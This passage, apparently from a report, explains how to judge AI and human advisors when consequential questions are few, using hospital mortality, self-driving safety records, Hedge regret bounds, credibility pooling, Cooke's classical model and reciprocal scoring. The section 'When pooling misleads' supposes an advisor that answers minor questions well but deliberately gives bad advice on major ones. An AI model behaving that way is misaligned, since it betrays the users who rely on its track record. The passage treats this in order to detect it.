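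With stake weights, the effective sample size has to reach 196. A record with the mix in the running example would need about 5,000 questions, 50 of them major, which is enough if the advisors differ by 0.02 in their weighted average. If they differ by 0.02 only on major questions and are equally good on minor ones, the weighted difference is about 0.01, and the record needs nearly 20,000 questions, 198 of them major. A record restricted to major questions would need 196, so weighting doesn't reduce the number of major questions needed to detect a difference confined to them. At ten major questions a year, collecting that many takes about 20 years.

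A record of ten major questions would reliably show only differences of about 0.09 or more in Brier score. That is more than four times the gap between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters, so ten questions are too few to rank good advisors, though they can identify a very poor one.

Comparing more than two advisors takes more evidence, because each comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Five advisors form ten pairs. If the evaluator divides the 5% allowance equally among them, each comparison needs about 333 questions instead of 196. *evalci* applies less conservative corrections, including Holm's method, which sets the strictest threshold for the smallest p-value and relaxes it for the rest. It corrects across all pairs, not just those a user might want to report.

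*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* adds an easy safeguard, comparing two samples from the same model. If the method finds a difference between them, it will also find false differences between advisors.

### Death rates in hospitals

Hospitals face the same shortage of evidence. According to *In-hospital mortality after stomach cancer surgery in Spain*, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality approved death rates for eight operations as measures of a hospital's quality. It chose operations that were often fatal and whose death rates varied widely between hospitals, so patients had the most to gain from choosing a good hospital.

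In 2004, Dimick, Welch and Birkmeyer asked how many US hospitals perform these operations often enough for their death rates to reveal poor care. They noted that some hospitals rarely perform some of them, so death rates may not always be a suitable measure.

*Assessment of variation in 30‐day mortality following cancer surgeries among older adults* later examined cancer operations on patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people. Over three years, a quarter of the hospitals performed fewer than 10 cancer operations in total. For each of nine types of cancer, a quarter performed fewer than three.

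*Feasibility of Comparing the Results of Pancreatic Resections between Surgeons* combined 21 studies with 6,727 patients and found an average death rate of 3.1% after removal of part or all of the pancreas. A hospital with twice that death rate would need more than 300 operations to have an 80% chance of showing up as worse than average. A short run of successes is even weaker evidence. An average surgeon would complete 20 operations without a death 53% of the time, and one with twice the average death rate would do so 28% of the time.

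Regulators also have to avoid accusing good surgeons. According to the pancreatic study, if a health system allows a false accusation rate of 0.1%, a surgeon who performs 50 operations a year stands out only with a death rate more than five times the average. The average is 3.1%, so that means about eight deaths a year, where one or two would be normal. With a looser threshold, regulators would catch more poor surgeons but also accuse more good ones.

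The UK publishes death rates for individual surgeons in several specialties. In *Individual surgeon mortality rates*, Harrison, Drake and colleagues (2016) examined whether such figures could identify surgeons with death rates up to five times the national norm, for operations ranging from thyroid surgery to removal of the oesophagus. They warned that for some procedures, the figures may lack the statistical power to do this. A surgeon with no recent deaths may therefore be excellent, or may have done few operations.

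### Miles driven by self-driving cars

In *Driving to safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. The death rate from road crashes in America was 1.09 per 100 million miles. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, Kalra and Paddock's best-known result is that self-driving cars would need to travel 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. The calculation is the same as for a flawless record on questions, with miles in place of questions. Dividing 3 by 1.09 per 100 million gives about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take more than 12 years to cover that distance.

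Showing that the cars are better than people takes much longer. Kalra and Paddock estimated that it would take 5 billion miles to show a 20% improvement, and concluded that test-driving alone could not establish safety before the cars went on sale. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objected that this estimate used a normal distribution, which is inaccurate when crashes are few, and proposed a method for records with up to ten fatal crashes. Cars 20% safer than people would still have about 44 deaths over 5 billion miles, so the objection matters more for improvements so large that only a handful of deaths occur.

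The robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. Waymo compares its crashes with the number expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas. The counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages. The intervals are calculated as if the human crash rates were known exactly.

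| Severity | Crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo does not report deaths separately because it has not driven far enough for a statistically meaningful comparison. Ten years after Kalra and Paddock's paper, the largest record of driverless travel is strong evidence about injuries but still can't settle the question of deaths on its own. The serious-injury result needed only a few hundred million miles because the improvement was so large. An AI advisor that was 95% less likely than its rivals to make a grave error would also be distinguishable from them fairly soon.

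Dividing the record makes it weaker evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers in each of three cities, but the three results are not equally strong.

| City | Miles driven | Serious-injury crashes expected of human drivers | Waymo crashes | 95% upper bound, as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 10.1 | 0 | 30% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 3.6 | 0 | 84% |
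| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 1.9 | 0 | 158% |

In Atlanta, drivers no safer than average would have had a 15% chance of a clean record over the same distance. Waymo also combines successive versions of its software, since separating them would leave too few crashes to analyse. Anyone judging an AI advisor has to decide whether to do the same when its developer replaces the underlying model. A record of only the current version may be very short, but a longer one includes results from earlier models.

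More human data would help little. Waymo's record has 34 airbag crashes in 71.1 million miles. Once the human record exceeds about 100 million miles, lengthening it further hardly narrows the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from Waymo's few crashes. Similarly, if an advisor has a short record, adding data to an already large human benchmark would hardly narrow the interval.

More miles also don't resolve disagreements about what to count. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) puts the reduction at 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco.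 Waymo's own figures for injury crashes show the largest reduction in San Francisco, at 90%. Both sets of results favour Waymo but differ on where it does best, probably because they count different crashes or compare Waymo with different drivers.

### Choosing among several advisors as results arrive

A user with several advisors doesn't have to wait for enough evidence to name the best one. The user can rely on all of them at first and shift towards those that do well. Arora, Hazan and Kale (2012), in *The Multiplicative Weights Update Method*, survey a family of algorithms that work this way, which researchers in many fields have used. One version, called Hedge, extends easily to unequal stakes:

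1. Give each of N advisors a trust of 1.
2. For each question, choose an advisor at random, with probabilities proportional to trust. If the answers are probabilities, average them in the same proportions instead.
3. When the question resolves, give each advisor a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and multiply its trust by e^(−ηwℓ), where w is the question's consequence weight.

The learning rate η determines how strongly the user reacts to errors. In the running example with four advisors, the best fixed value is about 0.0105. At that rate, an error on a minor question reduces the user's trust in an advisor by 1%, and an error on a major one reduces it by 65%. The first advisor, with five major errors, would end with 0.5% of its original trust. The second, with one major and 50 minor errors, would end with 21%, so the user would be about 39 times as likely to follow it as the first.

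The algorithm has a guaranteed limit on regret, which is how much more the user loses in total than someone who followed the best single advisor from the start. Let L be the user's expected weighted loss, L* the best advisor's weighted loss, and S the sum of the squared weights. The proof tracks the total trust in all advisors, which starts at N.

By an inequality due to Hoeffding, each question lowers the logarithm of total trust by at least η times the user's expected weighted loss, minus η²w²/8. After the last question, the logarithm is therefore at most ln N − ηL + η²S/8. It is also at least −ηL*, because the best advisor's own trust is part of the total. Combining the two gives

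L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηS/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / S), which gives

regret ≤ √(½ ln N × S).

With four advisors and the weights of the running example, the bound is 265, or 13% of the total weight of 1,990. With 1,000 equally weighted questions, it would be 2.6% of the total weight. The percentages differ so much because the bound divided by the total weight is √(ln N / (2n)), where N is the number of advisors and n is Kish's effective sample size.

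Adding a single question with a weight of 10,000 cuts the effective sample size from 39 to 1.4 and worsens the guarantee to about 69% of the total weight. The best learning rate also falls, because the algorithm has to react less to every other answer to avoid overreacting to that one. An error on one of the ten major questions then lowers trust in an advisor by only 3%.

The guarantee covers the worst case, and the actual regret will often be smaller. But most of the worst-case regret would remain even with better mathematics. Suppose all four advisors have equally good records when the large question arrives, and two answer yes while two answer no. Under any rule, one of the possible outcomes leaves an expected regret of at least 5,000, which is 42% of the total weight. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that even for equal stakes, a careful analysis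 of Hedge matches the known lower bound, so no other algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

Setting the best learning rate also requires knowing the sum of the squared weights in advance, and few users know how consequential their future questions will be. *Prediction with Expert Advice under Discounted Loss* (Chernov and Zhdanov, 2010) gives an algorithm whose guarantee holds at every point without knowledge of later weights, provided the weights never fall. If the minor questions in the running example come first, the guarantee is 26% of the total weight, about twice the figure for someone who knew all the weights beforehand. Real stakes fall as well as rise, so the method fits only some users.

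Other algorithms adjust to the losses they encounter. *Improved Second-Order Bounds for Prediction with Expert Advice* describes one that changes its learning rate based on the largest range of payoffs so far. *When Lower-Order Terms Dominate* (2025) notes that guarantees for such methods usually contain an extra term proportional to the largest loss. Researchers often treat this term as negligible because it doesn't grow with the number of questions. But in the example, the largest weight times ln 4 is 13,863, more than the total weight of all 1,001 questions, so the guarantee would be uninformative, up to a constant factor. The same paper notes that ignoring certain losses is sometimes better for an algorithm. This can keep one extreme result from determining whom the user trusts next, but the user still bears the loss.

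Brier scores allow a stronger guarantee than simple right-or-wrong losses if the user combines the forecasts by a slightly different formula and knows the largest weight in advance. The regret is at most half of ln N times the largest weight. For the original 1,000 questions, this bound is 69 units, or 3.5% of the total weight. Adding the question of weight 10,000 raises the bound to 6,931 units, or 58% of the new total.

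## Requiring a record on comparably consequential questions

A weighted score still includes questions quite unlike the one being asked. Someone about to make an unusually large decision may prefer a stakes-matched record, which leaves those questions out. Whoever compiles the record has to make several choices, such as where the stake bands begin and end, and the result is fair only if they make those choices before looking at the advisor's answers.

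### The matching procedure

Suppose a firm faces a decision with a stake of $3 million and wants to know whether to follow its AI advisor. It could proceed as follows:

1. Place the new question in a stake band, a range of stakes that the firm treats as comparable.
2. Collect every resolved question from that band. The relevant stake is the one estimated when someone asked the question, and questions that ended well count too.
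3. Check that the band contains a minimum number of questions, fixed in advance.
4. Report the advisor's score with its interval and the number of questions.
5. If there are too few questions, report that the advisor has no adequate record at this level, and apply a fallback rule.

The table shows what the firm might find. As in the earlier example, the record has 990 minor questions and 10 major ones, but the errors are different.

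| Stake band | Resolved questions | Errors | Error rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $10,000 | 800 | 16 | 2.0% | 1.1% to 3.2% |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 150 | 3 | 2.0% | 0.4% to 5.7% |
| $100,000 to $1 million | 40 | 1 | 2.5% | 0.1% to 13% |
| $1 million to $10 million | 10 | 2 | 20% | 2.5% to 56% |
| Over $10 million | 0 | – | – | – |

The advisor was wrong on 2.2% of all questions but on 20% of those in the relevant band. Because that band contains only ten questions, the true error rate there could be close to the overall rate or above 50%.

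How many questions to require depends on what the record is for. Actuaries face a similar problem when they decide how many claims a group of policyholders must have before its own record can set its premium. The textbook's *Chapter 12 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory* gives a rule for this threshold, called "full credibility". For the number of claims to fall within a fraction m of its expected value 90% of the time, the expected number must be at least (1.645/m)². A 5% margin requires 1,082 expected claims.

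If errors take the place of claims, an advisor with a 2% error rate needs about 54,000 questions to meet that standard. A margin of 50% requires only 11 errors, or about 540 questions, but even then only the lowest band in the table qualifies. A firm that wants to screen out very poor advisors can set a much lower minimum, such as ten questions, as long as it publishes the interval.

The fallback rule matters most for the largest decisions, because an advisor is least likely to have a record on them. The advisor in the table has none for a $20 million decision. The firm could pay for an independent review, or start with a trial order small enough to fall in a band with more questions. It could also use the advisor's record from the band below, if it makes clear that the record comes from smaller decisions. If the firm refused to consult an advisor without a record, the advisor could never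 build one. The firm should therefore record the advisor's answers on large decisions even while people make those decisions without it.

### What has to match besides the stake

Two questions with the same stake can have little else in common. An advisor that is good at predicting whether suppliers will go bankrupt may know little about patent law. One that does well on questions about next month may do badly on questions about the next five years, because small errors in its assumptions have more time to grow.

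The past major questions should also be about as difficult as the new one. If most of them were nearly settled when the firm asked them, a good record on them is weak evidence of how well the advisor will answer an open question. The firm can check this by comparing how uncertain other forecasters were about each question at the time.

The advisor's potential gain is the hardest condition to match. If its developer earns a commission when customers choose a particular supplier, the relevant record is its answers to questions where a commission was also at stake. Good answers to other equally consequential questions would not show whether the commission influenced its advice.

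Each extra condition shrinks the record. Suppose an advisor has answered 200 questions in the right stake band, all correctly, and each of the four conditions excludes half of the remaining questions. That leaves 12 or 13, and the 95% upper bound on the error rate rises from 1.5% to more than 20%.

Zheng and Zhang (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement*, measured this trade-off for matching by subject. They combined seven language models' answers to multiple-choice exam questions, giving more weight to models that had done well on practice questions. With five practice questions per subject, weights based on the matching subject gave 85.85% accuracy, compared with 86.52% for weights based on all subjects together. With 50 per subject, the matched weights gave 87.42%, compared with 86.78%. The differences are small, but they suggest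 that a closer match can reduce accuracy when it leaves too few questions.

A firm with a short record should therefore match on the one or two conditions most likely to change the quality of the advice. It can list the others as differences between the record and the new question.

### Bands or a gradual discount

Fixed bands can treat similar questions very differently. If a new question had a stake of $1.1 million, a past question with a stake of $9.9 million would count in full, while one with a stake of $900,000 would not count at all, even though its stake is much closer to the new question's.

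A smoother scheme discounts each past question by its distance from the new one in log stake:

weight = r^d, where d = |log₁₀(past stake / new stake)|.

Each tenfold difference in stake multiplies the weight by r, which is between 0 and 1. Suppose the stakes in the table's four lower bands are $3,000, $30,000, $300,000 and $3 million. If r is 0.1, the ten major questions have 61% of the weight and the estimated error rate for a $3 million question is 13%. If r is 0.5, they have 6% of the weight and the estimate is 3.1%, because each $3,000 question has an eighth of the weight of a $3 million question but there are 80 times as many $3,000 questions. A gradual discount therefore must be steep to keep the minor questions from dominating the result again.

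With r = 0.1, a smaller question's weight equals its stake divided by the new question's stake, so this scheme treats smaller questions exactly as money weights do. Questions larger than the new one count for more than it does under money weights, but for less under this scheme. If the concern is that the advisor gives worse advice when more is at stake, good answers to larger questions are at least as reassuring as good answers to equal ones, so the firm could use a band with no upper limit.

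An outsider can check bands by counting. Bands also require only a rough estimate of each stake, unless the stake is close to a band's limit.

### Partial pooling

Leaving out 990 answers wastes evidence if an advisor that is careful with minor questions also tends to be careful with major ones. Partial pooling therefore uses both records.

Insurers have done something similar for over a century. According to *Chapter 18 Credibility and Bonus-Malus*, Whitney proposed in 1918 that insurers predict the claims of a risk class by averaging its own claims with those of all classes. The Society of Actuaries gives the example of a driver with an accident frequency of 0.60 in a class that averages 0.20. The best forecast is probably between the two, since the driver may be careless or just unlucky.

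For an advisor, the credibility formula is

estimate = Z × major error rate + (1 − Z) × minor error rate

Z = n / (n + k).

Here n is the number of major questions and k determines how strongly the minor record counts. The advisor in the table erred on 2% of minor questions and on 2 of 10 major ones. If k is 40, Z is 0.2 and the estimate is 5.6%. If k is 5, Z is 0.67 and the estimate is 14%.

One can think of k as a number of imaginary major questions on which the advisor errs at the same rate as on minor ones. With k = 40, the firm adds 40 imaginary questions and 0.8 errors to the 10 real questions and 2 real errors, which gives 2.8 errors in 50 questions, or 5.6%. According to the textbook chapter, this equals the Bayesian estimate if the prior for the error rate is a beta distribution.

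The formula comes from minimising the expected squared error. Let W be the average variance of the result on a single major question, and V the variance of the true gap between advisors' major and minor error rates. If major questions are no harder on average and the minor error rate is known precisely, the estimate has an expected squared error of

Z²W/n + (1 − Z)²V.

This is smallest when Z = n / (n + W/V), so k = W/V. The smaller k is, the more accuracy differs between the bands. The last column of the table gives the typical gap (one standard deviation) that each k implies.

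| k | Weight on the major record | Estimated error rate | Typical gap between bands |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 67% | 14% | 5.7 percentage points |
| 40 | 20% | 5.6% | 2.2 percentage points |
| 200 | 5% | 2.9% | 1.0 percentage point |

The choice of k can change the decision. If a review costs $500,000 and would prevent a $5 million loss whenever the advisor is wrong, it is worthwhile when the error rate is above 10%. The firm should therefore pay for the review if k = 5 but not if k = 40.

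This advisor's record isn't enough to determine k, because two errors in ten may reflect a real weakness or bad luck. Having the advisor answer thousands more minor questions wouldn't help. The value of k depends on how much the gap varies from one advisor to another, so estimating it requires advisors with records in both bands.

Suppose five advisors each erred on 2% of minor questions. On ten major questions each, they made 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 errors, an average error rate of 6%. The textbook's method takes the variance of the five major error rates, 0.0080, and subtracts the variance expected from luck, 0.0056. The remaining 0.0024 estimates V, which gives a k of about 23. Since the group did worse on major questions, it makes sense to pull each advisor's estimate towards the group's 6% on those questions instead of the advisor's own 2% on minor ones. The first advisor's estimate is then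 10.3%.

If that advisor had made one error instead of two, the subtraction would give a negative variance and the method would fail. The textbook chapter warns of this problem and notes that actuaries sometimes choose k by judgement. Anyone who pools a short record should therefore show the estimate for several values of k.

### When pooling misleads

Pooling is most misleading when an advisor behaves differently because the stakes are high. Suppose k = 40 comes from data on honest advisors, and another advisor answers every minor question correctly but deliberately gives bad advice on half of the major ones. After five errors in ten major questions, its estimated error rate on major questions is only 10%. Before its first major question, the estimate is at its lowest, 0%, because n is zero and the formula uses only the minor record.

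The formula assumes that the advisor resembles those that supplied k. A user who suspects manipulation can't assume this and should rely on the matched record alone. Other users should still require the minimum number of major questions before pooling, and publish the matched record next to the pooled estimate.

Pooling can also give wrong results for ordinary reasons. If several major questions share a cause, n should be the effective number of independent questions. If the developer has replaced the underlying model, a k estimated from older models may no longer apply.

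### Matching compared with weighting

A method can be wrong because it is biased, meaning its estimates are too high or too low on average, or because its estimates vary by chance. Matching reduces bias by excluding unlike questions, but it increases variance because fewer questions remain. The table compares five ways to estimate an advisor's error rate on major questions when its error rate on minor ones is 2%. Each figure is the estimate's typical (root-mean-square) error in percentage points. The first two columns of figures assume 990 minor questions and 10 major ones, and the last assumes ten times as many of each.

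| Method | True major rate 2% | True major rate 20% | True major rate 20%, longer record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal counting | 0.4 | 17.8 | 17.8 |
| Pooling, k = 40 | 1.0 | 14.6 | 5.9 |
| Stake weighting, 100 to 1 | 2.2 | 11.0 | 9.2 |
| Pooling, k = 5 | 3.0 | 10.4 | 3.9 |
| Matching | 4.4 | 12.6 | 4.0 |

If the advisor is equally accurate at every stake, matching is the worst method because it discards useful evidence. If the advisor is much worse on major questions, matching is unbiased, but with only ten questions it does slightly worse than stake weighting or mild pooling. With 100 major questions, it does much better than stake weighting. Stake weighting stays equally biased however long the record grows, because minor questions keep half the weight, while pooling becomes less biased because Z approaches 1 as major questions accumulate.

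Stake weighting is designed to judge an advisor on its whole workload, but this comparison uses it to judge the advisor on one kind of decision.

Matching is also the easiest method to explain. A board can understand that an advisor was wrong on two of its ten decisions between $1 million and $10 million. The same advisor would get a stake-weighted score of 88.9%, which the board can't interpret without knowing why a major question counts a hundred times as much as a minor one. A pooled estimate is even harder to explain, because it depends on a k that the board can't observe.

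### Cooke's classical model

Risk analysts have long used a related method, the "classical model", for questions that existing data can't answer. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed it in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It tests experts on questions from their own field, then gives more weight to those who do well. Hanea and Nane, in *An in-depth perspective on the Classical Model*, call it the best-known method for combining experts' judgements that promotes evaluating their performance. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that it has been used to study nuclear safety, the long eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat, and the effect of melting ice sheets on sea levels.

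The test questions, called calibration or seed questions, have answers that the experts don't know but the analyst knows or will soon learn. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for *Salmonella* in 2016. The answer was 200.

Experts usually give a low figure, a median and a high figure for each question. They think the true value has a 5% chance of being below the low figure and a 5% chance of being above the high one. The three figures divide the possible values into four intervals with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over many questions, the true values should fall into the intervals in roughly those proportions.

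Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formulas. If N is the number of questions, pᵢ the stated probability of interval i and sᵢ the share of true values that fell into it, the mismatch is

T = 2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ).

The statistical accuracy, C, is the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the expert's probabilities were right. It comes from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.

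Suppose an expert answers ten questions, and the counts of true values in the four intervals are 0, 5, 5 and 0. Then T is 2.1 and C is 0.55. For an overconfident expert whose counts are 3, 2, 2 and 3, T is 15.0 and C is 0.0018, about 300 times lower.

An expert could get a good accuracy score with ranges so wide that they are useless, so the model also rewards informativeness:

I = average over questions of Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / rᵢ).

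Here rᵢ is the share of the plausible range that interval i covers. The analyst sets that range to contain every expert's figures and the true value, plus a 10% margin on each side. According to Cooke and colleagues, doubling I roughly corresponds to halving the width of an expert's 90% range.

The combined forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions. An expert's weight is proportional to C × I if C is at least a cutoff α, and zero otherwise. The analyst chooses the α that gives the combined forecast the best score on the calibration questions.

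Accuracy usually dominates this product because it varies far more than informativeness. Even if the overconfident expert in the example were twice as informative as the accurate one, the accurate expert would still get more than 99% of the weight.

### Does the weighting help?

Cooke and colleagues examined 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three-quarters of the experts were so poorly calibrated that a test at the 5% level would reject their probabilities. This is a good reason to test experts before combining their views, but it doesn't prove that the model's weights improve on a simple average.

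A direct test of performance weights would compare forecasts with the answers to the real questions, but those answers are rarely known. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore split the calibration questions. For a study with ten questions, they set the weights using eight, tested the combined forecast on the other two, and repeated this for all 45 possible splits. Performance weights had a better average combined score than equal weights in 26 of 33 studies, a result with a probability of 0.001 if the methods were equally good.

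When Colson and Cooke set and tested the weights on the same questions, performance weighting's combined score was typically 3.4 times that of equal weighting, but on held-out questions it was 1.4 times as high. Cooke and colleagues later found that performance weighting outperformed equal weighting in 42 of the 49 studies. Its held-out forecasts were less statistically accurate than equally weighted ones (0.43 against 0.54), but informative enough to have a better combined score.

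Individual weights can be very unstable. In a study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues calculated the experts' weights from every possible group of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of them, their share ranged from none to all of the weight, depending on which three questions were left out. The results therefore support the method in general more than any particular set of weights.

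### Criticisms and replies

Robert Clemen first asked whether the model worked on questions that had not been used to set the weights. Colson and Cooke report that he left out one question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, not a significant result. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage in 28 studies but none in a later analysis of 40.

Cooke replied that leaving out one question biases the test against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. If weights are proportional to how well each expert predicted the tosses, the experts get equal weight. Leaving out one tail gives the first expert four times the weight of the second, so the combined chance of tails falls from 50% to 32% when the toss to be predicted is a tail. Leaving out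 a head lowers the combined chance of heads by the same amount. The example shows a real bias, but it uses simpler weights than the classical model, so it doesn't show how much of the weak result the bias explains.

Differences between experts may also be luck, in which case good performance on calibration questions would not carry over to the real ones. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling answers between the experts in each panel 1,000 times. If the differences were luck, a panel's original average accuracy should exceed 95% of its shuffled averages in about 2.5 of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20. Experts who do poorly on some calibration questions therefore tend to do poorly on others, although this doesn't show that the pattern extends to the real questions.

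Critics also point out that the accuracy score is not a proper scoring rule. Colson and Cooke reply that the combined score with a cutoff is proper in the long run, but this gives limited assurance when there are only ten questions. They also criticise adding up Brier scores, because an expert who gives a coin a 50% chance of heads gets the same total after 100 heads in 100 tosses as after 50. But after 100 heads, an expert who had said 90% would score 0.01 per toss, against 0.25 for the expert who said 50%, so comparing Brier scores would still identify the better forecaster.

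Calleo criticises the accuracy score for treating calibration questions as independent even when they share a cause. An unexpected surge in terrorism, for example, can make an expert wrong about several regions at once. In his simulations of such questions, a test meant to reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. He estimated that sets of 21, 18 and 20 questions in three real studies provided only as much information as 11, 13 and 11 independent ones. These figures depend on how he modelled the shared causes, and for the first study the estimate ranged from about 8 to 15 under other assumptions.

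Correcting for shared causes made the accuracy score more trustworthy but did not improve the combined forecasts. Removing the cutoff helped much more. In the simulations, performance weights without a cutoff produced errors on new questions that were 14% to 19% lower than with equal weights. With the optimised cutoff, which usually left almost all the weight on one or two experts, errors ranged from 6% lower to 1% higher than with equal weights. The cutoff relies too heavily on a short record, as does a credibility formula with too small a k.

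### Calibration questions for language models

Some researchers now want language models to replace human experts in estimating the risks of AI. According to the workshop report *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), checking the calibration of these estimates against real outcomes is an unresolved problem. Calibration questions offer a partial check, because models can answer thousands of them with little compute.

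Zheng and Zhang's experiment adapts Cooke's idea but replaces his two scores with the logarithmic score. In their main tests, a model's weight is proportional to the geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the correct practice answers. A model that typically gave the correct answer 80% therefore has twice the weight of one that gave it 40%, a much smaller difference than Cooke's classical model would usually produce.

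On the harder of the two benchmarks, subject-matched weights gave 87.8% accuracy, compared with 83.8% for a simple average of the seven models. The best single model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 88.0%, so combining models did not improve accuracy over choosing the best one. But it did reduce confident mistakes, since the combination was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for the best single model.

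Another of their tests comes closer to the case of an advisor that fails only when it matters. They combined three real models with five artificial ones that were generally reliable but confidently wrong about economics. On economics questions, a simple average was right 67% of the time, compared with 85% using weights based on all subjects and 89% using weights based on economics alone. Matching the subject helped only because the artificial models also got the economics practice questions wrong.

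## Judging advice on questions that take years to resolve

Decisions often have high stakes because their effects last a long time, so restricting a record to consequential questions usually means waiting longer for results. A company learns within days whether its printers arrived, but it may need twenty years to learn whether it built a factory in the right place. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock describe a trade-off between rigour and relevance in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022). Evaluators can score short-range questions strictly, but those questions may have little bearing on policy. The most relevant questions may take decades to resolve, and by then it can be too late to act.

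### Models replaced before their answers resolve

Unlike a human forecaster, an AI model will usually be out of use by the time its ten-year forecasts resolve. A five-year forecast that GPT-4.5 made in 2025 will resolve in 2030, when hardly anyone will be deciding whether to rely on that model. Even specialised forecasting systems don't keep their lead for long. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind them.

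Suppose a developer replaces its model every year, and a firm asks each model 40 major questions that take five years to resolve. After ten years the firm has 200 scored answers, all from models it stopped using at least five years ago. The record may still be evidence about the developer, if its models tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses, but it contains no answers from the current model. Asking that model the old questions doesn't solve this, because its training data may include the answers.

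The first results can also mislead. Suppose an advisor gives each of 100 disasters a 10% chance of happening within ten years, and ten happen, one a year. After two years, two questions have resolved as yes and 98 are still open. The advisor's average Brier score is 0.81, while an alarmist who gave every disaster a 100% chance has a perfect 0. After ten years, the advisor's average is 0.09 and the alarmist's is 0.90. A question with a distant deadline can resolve early only if the event happens, so an evaluator who scores the record early is again judging forecasters by disasters alone. The evaluator can avoid this by leaving out every question whose deadline has not passed, or by asking for a separate probability for each year.

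### Reciprocal scoring

Another approach is to replace the missing outcome with other people's forecasts. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, propose the following procedure:

1. Recruit forecasters with strong records and divide them into two groups that can't communicate.
2. Ask each forecaster to predict the median forecast of the other group.
3. Reward each forecaster according to how close the prediction was, measured by squared distance.

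The scores are ready as soon as both groups have answered, even if the question is about the next century.

Forecasters could collect the reward without doing any research. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie are asked how many people pandemics will kill in the next hundred years, and get the reward only if they all give the same answer. They could all say zero, all repeat the 100 million they found in a quick search, or all do serious modelling and arrive at 500 million. In each case, nobody gains by changing their answer alone. But if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the serious modelling, and expect that anyone who does it will reach the same answer, they can get the reward only by doing it too.

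Karger and colleagues also give a more general model. Let θ be the true value, f a forecaster's answer, f̄ the average answer of the others, and e the effort she puts in. Her payoff is

−α(f − θ)² − π(f − f̄)² − C(e).

Here α is how much she cares about the truth, π is the size of the prize for agreement, and C(e) is the amount her effort subtracts from her payoff. Her research gives her an estimate, x, that is right on average and has variance 1/e. If the others all report their own estimates, their average will be close to θ, so x is her best guess of both θ and f̄, and she does best to report it. Her expected payoff is then −(α + π)/e − C(e), so a larger prize makes more research worthwhile.

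The scheme can still fail if a forecaster finds an important article in an obscure language but ignores it because she expects the other group to have missed it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams whose members share what they find. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. They also suggest keeping team membership anonymous, so that friends in different groups can't agree on an answer, and requiring everyone to contribute to the discussion.

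### Two tests with people

The first test used questions that resolved within a month, so that the researchers could check the forecasts against the outcomes. In June 2021, they asked 1,284 people to forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, including the oil price and new Covid cases in India. They told one group that $100 prizes would go to the forecasters with the best Brier scores, and told another that the prizes would go to those whose forecasts were closest to those of a panel of superforecasters. A control group could win the same prizes in a random draw. Seventeen superforecasters also took part.

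The table gives each group's median error, on a scale where the control group's mean is 0 and lower is better. The error in the last column also takes into account the low and high figures people gave to show their uncertainty.

| Group | Error of the central forecast | Error of the whole range |
|---|---|---|
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Reciprocal scoring | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Brier scoring | −0.53 | −0.61 |
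| Superforecasters | −0.87 | −0.82 |

The two scoring methods did not differ significantly on central forecasts (p = 0.40), and both groups did better than the control group. Brier scoring had a small advantage over the whole range (p = 0.03). The experiment shows that people work about as hard to match a skilled panel as to match reality, but it can't show whether a skilled panel is worth matching on a question about 2050.

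For the second test, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated in the summer of 2020 how many Americans would die of Covid, and how 13 policies or combinations of policies would change the number. The teams never communicated, but they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83 for deaths in 2020. Both expected a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, and their combined forecast was that it would save more than 40,000 that year.

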